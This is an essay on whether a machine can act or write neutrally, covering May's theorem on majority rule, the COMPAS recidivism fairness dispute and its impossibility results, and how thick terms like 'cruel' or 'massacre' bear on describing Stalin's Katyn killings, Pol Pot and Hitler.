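A machine that acts can't just report a probability. Jeffrey observed that people betting on whether the ice on a lake will hold can adjust their stakes to their confidence, but a skater can't choose to fall in only part way if the ice breaks. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.7 that a certain miner organised the strike. It must either arrest him or not, so its designer has to set a threshold for arrest, which implies a judgement about how bad it is to jail the wrong man.

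## Rules that treat groups or options alike

A designer who must set a threshold for arrest could at least set the same one for everybody. The rule would then be neutral in how it treats people, which is a kind of symmetry. Mathematicians can state such symmetries exactly, and for a vote between two options they are almost enough to determine the rule.

### Majority rule

Suppose a country has overthrown its dictator, and its parliament must either try him or exile him. Each member votes for trial (+1), votes for exile (−1) or abstains (0). A voting rule takes the list of votes and returns +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. We can require such a rule to meet three conditions.

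- *Anonymity*: the result depends only on the number of votes of each kind, not on who cast them.
- *Neutrality*: if all members reverse their votes, the result reverses too, and a tie stays a tie.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if trial wins or ties, and one member then moves towards trial, trial wins.

May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result and meets all three conditions: anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. *May's Theorem*, a set of University of Georgia lecture slides, explains the proof with seven voters. Suppose three vote for trial, three vote for exile and one abstains. If trial won, neutrality would make exile win once everyone had reversed their votes. But there would still be three votes on each side, so by anonymity the result couldn't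 change, and it must therefore be a tie. If the abstainer now votes for trial, positive responsiveness makes trial win, and trial keeps winning as more voters join that side. By neutrality, the same holds for exile.

Other rules break at least one condition. Giving the speaker two votes breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for a trial breaks neutrality, because it favours exile. A rule that always declares a tie treats all members and both options alike, and fails only because the votes don't affect the result.

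A programmer could implement majority rule without any opinion about dictators. But anonymity protects only people who have a vote, so the rule can treat all voters alike and still ignore the families of the dictator's prisoners if those families can't vote. Neutrality likewise applies only to the two options on the ballot. If 51 members of a parliament of 100 vote to imprison the other 49, the motion passes by the same rule as any other motion. Many constitutions deliberately break neutrality by making it harder to take away people's rights than to preserve them.

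Someone also has to decide that there are only two options. Suppose amnesty is a third, and three members rank the options as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | trial | exile | amnesty |
| Diplomat | exile | amnesty | trial |
| Loyalist | amnesty | trial | exile |

Trial beats exile by two votes to one, exile beats amnesty by two to one, and amnesty beats trial by two to one. The majority's preferences are therefore cyclical, even though each member's are transitive. (The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory May*, a computer-checked proof of a more general version of May's theorem, allows the group's preferences to be intransitive.) If parliament first votes between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides what happens to the dictator.

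No symmetrical rule can pick a single winner here. If we replace trial with exile, exile with amnesty and amnesty with trial throughout the table, the prosecutor gets the diplomat's old ranking, the diplomat gets the loyalist's and the loyalist gets the prosecutor's. An anonymous rule doesn't depend on who holds which ranking, so its winner must stay the same. But a neutral rule's winner must change with the swap, from trial to exile, for example. Only a three-way tie satisfies both demands, and parliament would then have to break it by some other means.

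### The dispute over COMPAS

Symmetry between groups of people is harder to achieve than symmetry between voters. COMPAS bases its risk scores for American defendants on a questionnaire that covers topics such as earlier arrests, work, housing and friends' criminal behaviour, but not race. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. ProPublica counted any score above 4, on the scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

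| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| High-risk label among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share of high-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued from the two middle rows that the program was biased against black defendants, because its errors tended to harm them, while its errors about white defendants tended to be lenient. The developer, then called Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, as the bottom row shows. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, now called equivant, objects that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the groups' different rates of reoffending.

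*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its dataset, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake also changes the bottom row of the table but has little effect on the two middle rows, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures constrain each other. Four quantities describe how a program that labels people high-risk or low-risk performs on a group:

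- the base rate, $p$, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value, $PPV$, is the share of high-risk people who reoffend;
- the false negative rate, $FNR$, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label;
- the false positive rate, $FPR$, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label.

They satisfy the equation

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

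This follows from counting. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and in both groups the $PPV$ is 0.7 and the $FNR$ is 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

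The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the program finds the same share of each group's reoffenders. But among people who would never reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to get that label, and this can happen without anyone disliking group A.

The conflict disappears if base rates are equal, because the equation then gives both groups the same false positive rate. It also disappears if the program makes no mistakes. For labels, it is enough that the program never wrongly labels anyone high-risk, even if it misses some reoffenders, because the $PPV$ is then 1 and the false positive rate is 0 whatever the base rates are.

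Reporting probabilities instead of labels does not avoid the conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions on a score. *Calibration within groups* requires that, of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. *Balance for the positive class* requires that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. *Balance for the negative class* requires the same for non-reoffenders.

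Let $x$ be the average score of reoffenders and $y$ the average score of non-reoffenders. If both balance conditions hold, $x$ and $y$ are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad (1-p)\,y = p\,(1-x)$$

If $x$ is 1, $y$ must be 0, and the score predicts perfectly. Otherwise $p/(1-p)$ equals $y/(1-x)$, which is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a human judge who estimates risk.

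Meeting the conditions approximately is easier, though Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can come very close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes research on 18 real datasets that found many models with only small differences between groups on several conflicting measures. The theorem may therefore matter less in practice than its fame suggests, although someone still has to decide which differences are small enough.

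Chouldechova calculates that lowering COMPAS's false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the label equally reliable for both groups, would raise the false negative rate for black defendants to about 70%, so the program would miss most black reoffenders. Letting the label's reliability differ slightly between the groups allows much more balanced error rates. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best approach in some cases, and a court could adopt it by setting a different cut-off for each group. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that a calibrated score can equalise one kind of error, such as false negatives, but that this is no better than replacing some of an existing program's predictions with random ones.

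### The case that fairness criteria express different values

Many scholars conclude that scoring people by any rule requires choosing between moral ideas of fairness. Johnson interprets the demand for equal false positive rates as a version of the argument from inductive risk, since it gives special weight to one kind of error. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman points out that the maxim "treat like cases alike" can't settle the COMPAS dispute, because it supports both sides. ProPublica found that people who behaved alike had received different labels, while Northpointe found that people with the same label behaved alike.

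If a high-risk label added ten months to a sentence, then by ProPublica's figures black defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would serve on average about two months longer than white defendants who wouldn't have. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

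Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they take the balance between the two kinds of error as evidence of this. ProPublica's tables contain 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for black defendants, and 349 false positives and 461 false negatives for white defendants. This looks as if somebody minded jailing harmless white people more than jailing harmless black people. But Hellman warns that the balance also depends on base rates. A program that weighed both errors the same way for everyone could still produce unequal ratios, so unequal ratios justify suspicion but do not prove unfairness.

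*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) connects such measures to older disputes in political philosophy. Egalitarians want qualified people to have equal chances whatever their background, so they have a reason to compare how often a program recognises qualified members of each group. Liberals such as Robert Nozick favour equal treatment regardless of the outcome, and some writers take equal treatment to mean ignoring group membership. If these philosophies conflict, a statistical formula can't show which one is right.

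### The case for calibration

The proofs show only that certain statistics can't all be equal, not that fairness requires them to be. Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of these statistics are poor measures of fairness. He imagines giving people coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigning the people to room A or room B. A program must predict whose coin will land heads. It reports the labelled chance as its probability, and predicts heads if that chance is above 0.5. The program ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do as well. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

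| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The program does worse in room B on every measure of error, even though the base rates are equal, because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 0.5 and are therefore harder to predict. It violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collects from the literature, and satisfies only calibration within groups. Since nobody in room B has been wronged, he concludes that fairness can't require the other ten.

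Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue for judging a program by its marginal cases, so that the least suspicious black person it flags is as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. A single threshold on an accurate score achieves this, but false positive rates also depend on people far from the threshold. In the earlier example, the program labelled 150 of the 500 non-reoffenders in group A high-risk. If the police brought in another 1,000 plainly harmless members of group A and the program labelled them all low-risk, the false positive rate would fall from 30% to 10% without helping any of the 150 people it had wrongly labelled.

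Hedden also has a positive argument for calibration. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% risk for one group and a 50% risk for another, a judge would have to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions even this, arguing that we don't consider ordinary hiring unfairly biased merely because it isn't calibrated, and that algorithms shouldn't have to meet a different standard.

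A more common objection to Hedden's argument is that race, unlike being in a particular room, has been a basis for centuries of oppression. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that when a program performs worse for a disadvantaged group because of past injustice, the difference matters morally. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of a reply to Hedden, the criteria aren't necessary for every system but may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones.

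Hedden grants that his example is unrealistic, but answers that one counterexample is enough to refute a necessary condition. He is right if the condition is meant to apply to any two groups. But his counterexample doesn't refute the narrower claim that fairness requires equal error rates between groups when one has oppressed the other. Hedden would say that the injustice then lies in society or in how judges use the scores, and that reforming these may be better than changing the program. He also allows that decision-makers might use different thresholds for different groups. So one can accept his defence of calibrated predictions without accepting a single threshold for decisions.

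A single threshold makes sense if errors are equally bad whoever suffers them. Robert Long argues that the threshold should differ between groups when errors harm one group more. If high bail would make a poor defendant lose his job and his flat but only annoy a rich one, a court that gives their interests equal weight might set a higher threshold for imposing high bail on the poor defendant.

Calibration isn't enough for fairness either, as Hedden acknowledges. Suppose a program gives every member of group A a score of 0.5 and every member of group B a score of 0.2, which are the groups' base rates. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a rule of jailing everyone who scores above 0.4 would jail everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

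Lily Hu argues that a score can be calibrated for black and white people, or for men and women, but not for every possible group unless it predicts perfectly. COMPAS scores, for example, were approximately calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high-risk. Someone has to choose the groups before a rule can treat them alike, just as someone has to choose the options on a ballot.

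The defenders of calibration are right that the impossibility proofs alone don't show that every program is unfair. But this doesn't make the choice of a criterion value-free. An engineer might calibrate her scores only to make them accurate. If she then claims that the scores are fair, or that a court should use one threshold for everyone, she is relying on a view about what people owe each other. Hedden's view may be right, but he supports it with a moral argument based on an example about rooms and coins rather than with a mathematical proof.

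Perhaps no statistical criterion captures what matters. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a program that predicts crime with one that processes camera footage, and argues that the two would still seem morally different even if their false positive rates were equal. If that is right, a developer could equalise every figure in the COMPAS table without settling whether a court should judge people by such predictions.

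### Leaving out the group label

The simplest way to treat groups alike is to leave group membership out of the machine's inputs, but this doesn't guarantee equal error rates. COMPAS didn't use race as an input, and its error rates still differed by race. The rule in Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't use the group label either, and their theorem still applies to it.

Other information can stand in for the label. A dictator who wants to deport a minority could delete ethnicity from his program's data and select people by village and mother tongue instead. The same thing can happen unintentionally. Hellman describes a lender's program that learns to predict repayment from postcodes. Because housing is segregated, it may reject nearly the same black applicants as a program that used race. In another of her examples, loosely based on a real case, a program marks down job applicants who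 attended certain women's colleges.

To forbid such proxies, we have to define them, and the obvious definitions have awkward results. If a proxy is any trait that correlates strongly with the protected one, the women's colleges are a doubtful case, because most women didn't attend them. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1979 when it declined to treat being a veteran as a proxy for being male. Almost all veterans were men, but non-veterans included both sexes. If a proxy is instead a trait that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected one, postcodes don't count, since they also carry information about income.

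Suppose a hiring program favours applicants who studied mathematics. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, and Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann suggest that this steering is part of what it is to be a man or a woman. On their view, a program that uses data on what applicants studied is already using data on their sex. Others think we can separate a person's sex from the traits that signal it. Deciding whether two applicants are alike "except for sex" therefore depends on a disputed theory of what sex is.

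Removing the label doesn't correct the records either. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but researchers can check it only against arrests. Suppose 40% of each of two groups commit another crime, and the police catch three-quarters of the offenders in the first group and half in the second. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A score that matches those records perfectly will rate the first group as more dangerous, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI statistics she consulted, so the share of offenders caught could differ considerably between groups. Some scholars recommend using only arrests for violent crime, which they consider less subject to bias.

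Sometimes a rule treats groups less equally when it ignores which group a person belongs to. In a variant of Hedden's example, the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. A program can then give calibrated scores only by looking at which room a person is in. Hedden thinks that if fairness can't require both blindness and calibration, we should give up blindness. Northpointe offered a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County didn't use it, so a woman there could receive the same high-risk label as a man who was considerably more likely to reoffend.

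## Describing dictators and mass murderers without judging them

Philosophers call a term thick if it seems to describe and evaluate at once. Much of the vocabulary for rulers who kill is thick, including "cruel", "tyrant" and "massacre". Similarly, "high risk" beside a defendant's name gives a judge both a prediction and a warning. A thin term such as "wrong" evaluates but hardly describes, while "shot" only describes. If a neutral machine has to write about Hitler, Stalin or Pol Pot, the communist leader who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, its designer has to decide which of these words it may use and what its account would lose without them.

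### Died, killed, massacred, murdered

In March 1940 Stalin and other members of the Soviet Politburo approved a proposal from Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, to shoot thousands of Polish prisoners without charge or trial. Many were officers and policemen whom Soviet forces had captured the previous autumn. Beria's men shot them that April and May. The killings are named after the Katyn forest near Smolensk, where some of them took place. In 1959 the head of the KGB put the number of victims at 21,857. The machine could describe these events in at least four ways.

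1. 21,857 people died.
2. 21,857 people were killed.
3. 21,857 people were massacred.
4. 21,857 people were murdered.

It is true that the prisoners "died", but it would also be true if they had caught typhus. Readers assume that a writer who knew about a killing would mention it, so they will wrongly conclude that the prisoners were not killed. That matters here because the Soviet government spent half a century offering other explanations, all of them compatible with "died". Stalin suggested to Polish leaders in 1941 that the prisoners had escaped to Manchuria, and from 1943 until 1990 Soviet officials blamed the Germans.

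"Killed" rules out disease but not battle, and many of these people were soldiers. "Massacred" adds that the victims were numerous and couldn't defend themselves. "Murdered" adds that the killing was deliberate and unlawful, but doesn't specify whether the victims died together or one at a time over many years. In *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979), the philosopher Roy Bhaskar set out a similar series about Nazi Germany and argued that "massacred" was both the most evaluative description and the most accurate.

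He was right about the four sentences, but the machine could instead write that in the spring of 1940 Soviet secret police shot 21,857 unarmed Polish prisoners without trial, on the orders of Stalin and his colleagues. This contains no evaluative word and is more accurate than any of the four, which don't even mention who did the killing. The flat wordings mislead because they are vague, and adding detail fixes that. A machine that has room for only one word, as in a headline or a database column, can't add detail. "Massacre" then conveys far more than "deaths", and a designer who bans it for the sake of neutrality makes the machine less accurate.

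### Definitions that a program could apply

"Dictator", "murder" and "genocide" all have written definitions, so a machine could apply them by rule instead of relying on intuition about what the words mean.

*Democracy and Dictatorship Revisited* (2010), by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland, counts a country as a democracy only if voters elect the legislature, voters or the legislature choose the head of government, more than one party competes, and power has changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the present government to office. It classifies every other regime as a dictatorship. A program could check most of these conditions from election records, and Stalin, Pol Pot and Hitler (from 1933) would all count as dictators.

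The rule would also count some unexpected people as dictators. Botswana failed the fourth condition for decades because one party won every election from independence in 1966 until 2024, when it lost and left office peacefully. The political scientists knew that their rule would misclassify some democracies, and they preferred this error to the opposite one, which is the kind of choice Rudner described. They also left repression out of the definition so that researchers could test whether dictatorships repress people more without assuming the answer. That is a good reason in a research project, but a user who asks whether somebody was a dictator probably isn't asking about changes of government, and the word will still sound like a reproach when the machine applies it to a mild president of Botswana.

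At common law, murder is unlawful killing with malice aforethought, which is roughly an intention to kill or seriously injure. "Unlawful" refers to some system of law, and dictators control theirs. If a decision of the Politburo made the Katyn shootings lawful in 1940, a program that applied the law of the place would not classify them as murder. The four Allied powers that tried the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg foresaw this defence. Their charter of 1945 made the murder of civilians a crime against humanity "whether or not in violation of the domestic law" of the country, and the murder of prisoners of war a war crime. Prosecutors from one of the four powers, the Soviet Union, accused the Germans of the Katyn shootings, but the judges didn't mention the charge in their verdict.

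The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined "genocide" in 1944. The 1948 United Nations convention defines it as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, as such. Earlier drafts also protected political groups. The Soviet Union opposed this, as did several other governments, some of which worried about their freedom to put down rebels at home.

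The Genocide Convention's omission of political groups has strange consequences in Cambodia. Around 1.7 million people died under Pol Pot. Most belonged to the Khmer majority, as he did, and his government killed many of them as class enemies or suspected traitors. In 2018 a court backed by the United Nations convicted two of his surviving colleagues of genocide against the Vietnamese minority, and one of them also of genocide against the Cham, a Muslim people. It treated the far more numerous Khmer deaths as crimes against humanity. A machine that applied the convention would have to sort Pol Pot's victims by ethnicity to classify their deaths. It would also have to infer his intentions from incomplete records and decide how sure to be.

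A machine that applies a published definition holds Stalin and Churchill to the same standard, and critics can check its work. But the definition reflects the purposes of the people who shaped it, and some of the people who shaped the definition of genocide were protecting themselves.

### Strauss on the concentration camp

No convention defines "cruel", the word Leo Strauss chose for his attack on Max Weber's demand that scholars keep evaluations apart from facts. In *Natural Right and History*, a series of University of Chicago lectures that later became a book, Strauss (1949) asked what would happen to a sociologist who followed Weber and studied a concentration camp.

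The sociologist could describe everything the guards did, and perhaps analyse their motives, but he couldn't call them cruel. Any reader who wasn't stupid would see that they were cruel. The sociologist would see it too, and by avoiding the word he would suppress something he knew. Strauss said this procedure violated the intellectual honesty that Weber prized. He compared it to a children's game in which you lose if you say certain words, while your playmates do all they can to make you say them. In the book he added that the factual description would turn into "a bitter satire".

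Strauss also thought that scholars need evaluations to identify what they are studying. Weber had written about the bad effect of Puritanism on the arts. Strauss argued that this effect was interesting only because a genuine religion had caused a decline in real art, and that nobody would care if a dying superstition had led people to produce trash. In his view, a scholar who refuses to make such distinctions has to accept as religion, art or knowledge whatever people present as such. He will then fall for every deception and self-deception of the people he studies. A political historian, by contrast, doesn't simply accept a blundering general's account of his own campaign.

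The danger described in this second argument is real. A program that avoided loaded words by copying the terms in the documents would adopt the killers' own vocabulary. Beria's proposal called for the "supreme measure of punishment", and the SS wrote of "special treatment" when it meant killing. But correcting those terms depends more on evidence than on value judgement. The prisoners in Beria's proposal had no trial, so "punishment" is a misleading word for what happened to them, and even an admirer of Stalin could establish that.

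The argument about cruelty is weaker than it looks because its two halves are in tension. If every reader can tell from the facts alone that the guards were cruel, an author who omits the word may be coy, but he has still described the camp adequately. Strauss's complaint applies better to descriptions that leave out the details as well as the word. Readers can see the cruelty in "The guards gave prisoners 200 grams of bread a day and beat those who fell behind at work", but not in "The administration maintained discipline and adjusted rations".

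Weber's defenders can also point out that, under his demand, a sociologist can describe the camp and then add, as her own judgement, that the guards were cruel.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a more detailed reply in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, distinguishing two senses of "value judgement". People make a characterizing judgement when they estimate how far a recognised type of thing is present in a particular case, and an appraising judgement when they approve or disapprove of it. In Nagel's example, a physiologist who says that an animal is anaemic compares its blood with a somewhat vague standard, the normal number of red cells. She may also think that anaemia is bad for the animal, but she doesn't need to think so to make the diagnosis. She also can't consistently deplore the animal's anaemia unless she can first establish that it has the condition.

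In the same way, Nagel thought, a sociologist can judge that an attitude is mercenary without disapproving of it. He admitted that "cruel" normally expresses disapproval, and that it is often inconvenient to separate describing something from judging its worth. But he observed that physicists also express disapproval when they call a clock inaccurate or a pump inefficient, and nobody concludes from this that physics can't be neutral.

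*Leo Strauss's Confrontation with Max Weber* (1997) objects that Nagel never showed why characterizing judgements are more valid than appraising ones. He didn't, but he needed to show only that someone can make a characterizing judgement without making an appraising one. A more serious problem is that a physiologist has an independent measure of anaemia, the red cell count, but it isn't clear what a sociologist would count to find out whether a guard was cruel. If she could recognise cruelty only by seeing that certain ways of hurting people are wrong, removing the appraisal would leave no characterizing judgement.

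Strauss conceded that avoiding evaluation is legitimate and indispensable within limits, because a scholar has to know a thing before she can evaluate it. So he and Weber agreed that she should first establish what happened in the camp, but disagreed over whether she could stop there and still claim to have understood it.

### Taking "cruel" apart

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he thought such concepts were guided by the world and also guided action. Someone who calls a nurse cruel for gently changing a bandage is wrong about the nurse, and learning that a guard is cruel gives us a reason to keep prisoners away from him. Williams thought this was enough to refute the simplest versions of the fact-value distinction. Väyrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, distinguishes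 two easily confused questions: how a thick term combines description with evaluation, and whether the evaluation is part of the term's meaning at all.

Philippa Foot had already used a thick term, "rude", to attack the rule that no evaluation follows from purely descriptive premises. She argued in 1958 that nobody could accept that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect and consistently deny that it is rude. "Rude" expresses disapproval, so an evaluation does follow from a description.

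R. M. Hare answered Foot with the example of an insulting word for Germans. By reasoning like Foot's, anyone who accepted that a man was a native of Germany would have to accept that the insult applied to him, and would therefore have to despise him. This is absurd, and Hare thought the way out was to use the neutral word "German" instead. He conceded that thick terms rarely have neutral equivalents in ordinary speech, but thought we could make some, for example by putting "rude" in quotation marks. Foot's argument contains the reply that preferring another word doesn't make the first one false. A dried plum is still a prune, even if someone hates the word "prune" and insists on "dried plum".

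If Hare is right, the machine could use a version of "cruel" that covers the same acts without condemning them. John McDowell argued in 1981 that there may be no such version. He asked whether an outsider who didn't share a community's evaluations could learn to apply its thick terms to new cases. If a description alone fixed which acts count as "chaste", the encyclopedia's example, an outsider could master the word with no idea why anyone cared about chastity. McDowell thought she couldn't, and Williams agreed, saying that an anthropologist must at least imagine accepting the point of the word.

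Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) gives counterexamples in both directions to one neutral definition of "cruel", "causing severe suffering". Before there were anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they weren't usually cruel. And a man who lures a talented young person into debauchery to ruin her talent may be very cruel even if she never feels any pain.

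A definition of "cruel" could require the person to enjoy the suffering he causes, but this leaves out an official who starves a district without enjoying it. It could require more suffering than the purpose demands, but then a torturer who stops as soon as he has the names isn't cruel. Adding "without justification" correctly excludes the surgeon and includes the torturer, but only because "justification" is an evaluative word. These failures suggest that a programmer would find a neutral definition hard to write, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

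Putnam also noted that a historian may be simply describing when he calls a king exceptionally cruel or reports that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions. He concluded that "cruel" doesn't belong on either side of a line between facts and values. Simon Blackburn thinks instead that tone and context supply much of the attitude such flexible words convey, as when somebody says "fat" with a sneer. An admirer of Stalin might say that he was cruel and that the country needed it. If the admirer isn't misusing the word, disapproval can't be a fixed part of its meaning. A defender of Putnam could answer that the admirer still counts cruelty against Stalin but thinks something else outweighed it.

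Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise in 2009. They think that a thick term contains a separate evaluation, such as "bad", but that the evaluation helps to determine which cases the term covers. On this kind of definition, an act is cruel if it harms someone in one of the ways that make any such act bad. The description limits the term to acts that harm people, and the evaluation picks out the relevant harms. This explains why McDowell's outsider cannot apply the term reliably, since she knows that it concerns harm but not which harms the community considers bad. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, McDowell's argument works only against those who think that some description covers exactly the same cases as the thick term.

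Elstein and Hurka's account separates description from evaluation, but it doesn't help the machine. Without "bad", their definition of "cruel" reduces to harming someone in some way, which would include a surgeon and a parking warden. Of the views described here, only Hare's allows for a neutral word that can replace "cruel", and even he admitted that we would usually have to invent it. The machine would do better to drop "cruel" and report what the guards did.

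John Dupré argues in *Fact and Value* that we lose something by giving up words like "violent". Calling the United States a violent country gives politicians a reason to reduce violence and other people a reason not to live there, whereas he thinks a bare number is of no interest. This seems too strong, since a murder rate will interest anyone who wants to be safe, though the reader has to supply that preference. Nearly all readers will supply one when the machine describes a camp, but fewer will when it describes a regime's policy on interest rates.

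### Should historians judge?

Historians have long disagreed about whether they should condemn people when they could avoid it. In 1887 Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton, a Cambridge professor whose history of the papacy he thought too kind to popes who had supported persecution. Acton refused to judge popes and kings more leniently than other men. If anything, he thought, historians should presume against them, because power tends to corrupt. He wanted one moral code for every age and rank. Apart from that presumption, his rule is neutral in treatment, since it applies equally to whoever ordered a killing, but it produces mostly condemnations.

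In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) and a later essay, Herbert Butterfield defended describing atrocities without condemning them, a practice Strauss considered dishonest. Butterfield thought that a moral verdict adds nothing to our understanding of how an event came about, and that it tempts historians to stop explaining too soon. He was a Methodist lay preacher, and he doubted that one sinner had the standing to judge another. He still believed that history could serve morality, but he thought a historian did this better by describing a massacre or a persecution in concrete detail than by denouncing it.

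Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Historical Inevitability* (1953) mainly attacks determinism. If impersonal forces produce everything people do, blaming Stalin makes no more sense than blaming the weather. Berlin argued that people who claim to believe this don't talk or think as if they did, and that doing so would change their language almost beyond recognition. Historians describe people with motives and purposes in ordinary language, which carries some evaluation. Removing that evaluation would not make a history neutral either. A program that wrote "conditions led to the signing of the order" would suggest that Stalin had no choice, which is a disputed claim about free will.

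E. H. Carr replied in *What Is History?* (1961) that a ruler's private vices concern the historian only if they affected events, and that historians should judge institutions and policies instead of individuals. They should condemn slavery, for example, but needn't judge each slave-owner. He added that denouncing one man can be a way of excusing everyone else, and that many Germans were glad to hear about Hitler's personal wickedness because it spared them a verdict on the society that had produced him. Berlin later protested that he had never urged historians to moralise, but had claimed only that they couldn't remove all evaluation from their language.

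Carr had a point about Hitler, who relied on many other people to carry out his crimes. But Carr's advice to condemn institutions rather than individuals still requires a value judgement. Only Butterfield offers much support to the designer of a neutral machine, and even his reasons depend on his religion and his view of what history is for. A designer who adopted his policy would need her own reasons for it.

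### Motorways and murders

A 600-page biography of Hitler could spend 300 pages on motorways and 300 on murders, use no evaluative words, and contain only true sentences. It would still be grotesque, because readers take the space an author gives to a subject as a sign of its importance.

Nagel agreed with Weber that scholars can choose a subject because it matters to them and still study it objectively. That is a good defence of a scholar who writes a monograph on Hitler's motorways, but it doesn't cover a biography of him. Someone who asks who Hitler was hasn't chosen between the motorways and the murders, so the biographer has to, and answering the question consists mostly of making that choice.

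A programmer could try to allocate the pages of a Hitler biography by rule. If she allocated them by the hours he spent on each activity, the book would be largely about architecture and his mealtime monologues. If she used the number of deaths, it would contain almost nothing about how he came to power. Using the number of surviving documents would favour offices that kept good files and didn't burn them. To allocate pages by consequences, she would have to decide which consequences count. Copying the average proportions of existing biographies would probably produce a sensible book, because those biographers had already judged what mattered.

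Even with the right proportions, the arrangement of the facts matters. "Hitler's government built motorways, although it murdered six million Jews" and "Hitler's government murdered six million Jews, although it built motorways" report the same two facts, but the first sounds like a defence and the second sounds deranged. Dividing the book into a chapter on roads and a chapter on killing also hides the fact that the regime made Jewish prisoners work on the roads. Crediting Hitler with the idea of motorways would be a mistake too, since Konrad Adenauer, then mayor of Cologne, opened one from Cologne to Bonn in 1932.

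### What the machine can still write

The machine's safest option is to give a detailed account of who did what, with dates, numbers and sources. People who disagree about Stalin can check it, and most readers can judge the Katyn shootings for themselves. The designer still has to choose what to include and how to classify it.

The machine can also report judgements without making them. "Most historians hold Stalin responsible for mass murder" is a factual claim about historians, and it could be true even if they were all wrong. A program that has learned from millions of texts how people use "cruel" might predict quite accurately which acts English speakers would call cruel, something a definition fails to do. It could then report this as a fact about English speakers.

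If the machine reports other people's judgements, its designer has to choose whom to quote. In a 2019 survey by the Levada Centre, a Russian polling organisation, 70% of respondents thought that Stalin had played a positive role in their country's history. The machine could quote historians, the respondents or both, and each choice would leave readers with a different impression. It makes sense to prefer historians on factual matters, because they have read the archives, but it is less obvious that this makes them authorities on right and wrong. A vague attribution such as "widely regarded as a monster" is worse than naming either group, because readers can't tell who made the judgement.

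The machine can also apply a standard and name it. "Under the 1948 convention, the killing of the Cham was genocide" leaves readers free to think that the convention is too narrow. If the user supplies the standard, the machine needn't endorse it. Usually the user supplies none, so the designer's choice of standard can decide the answer.

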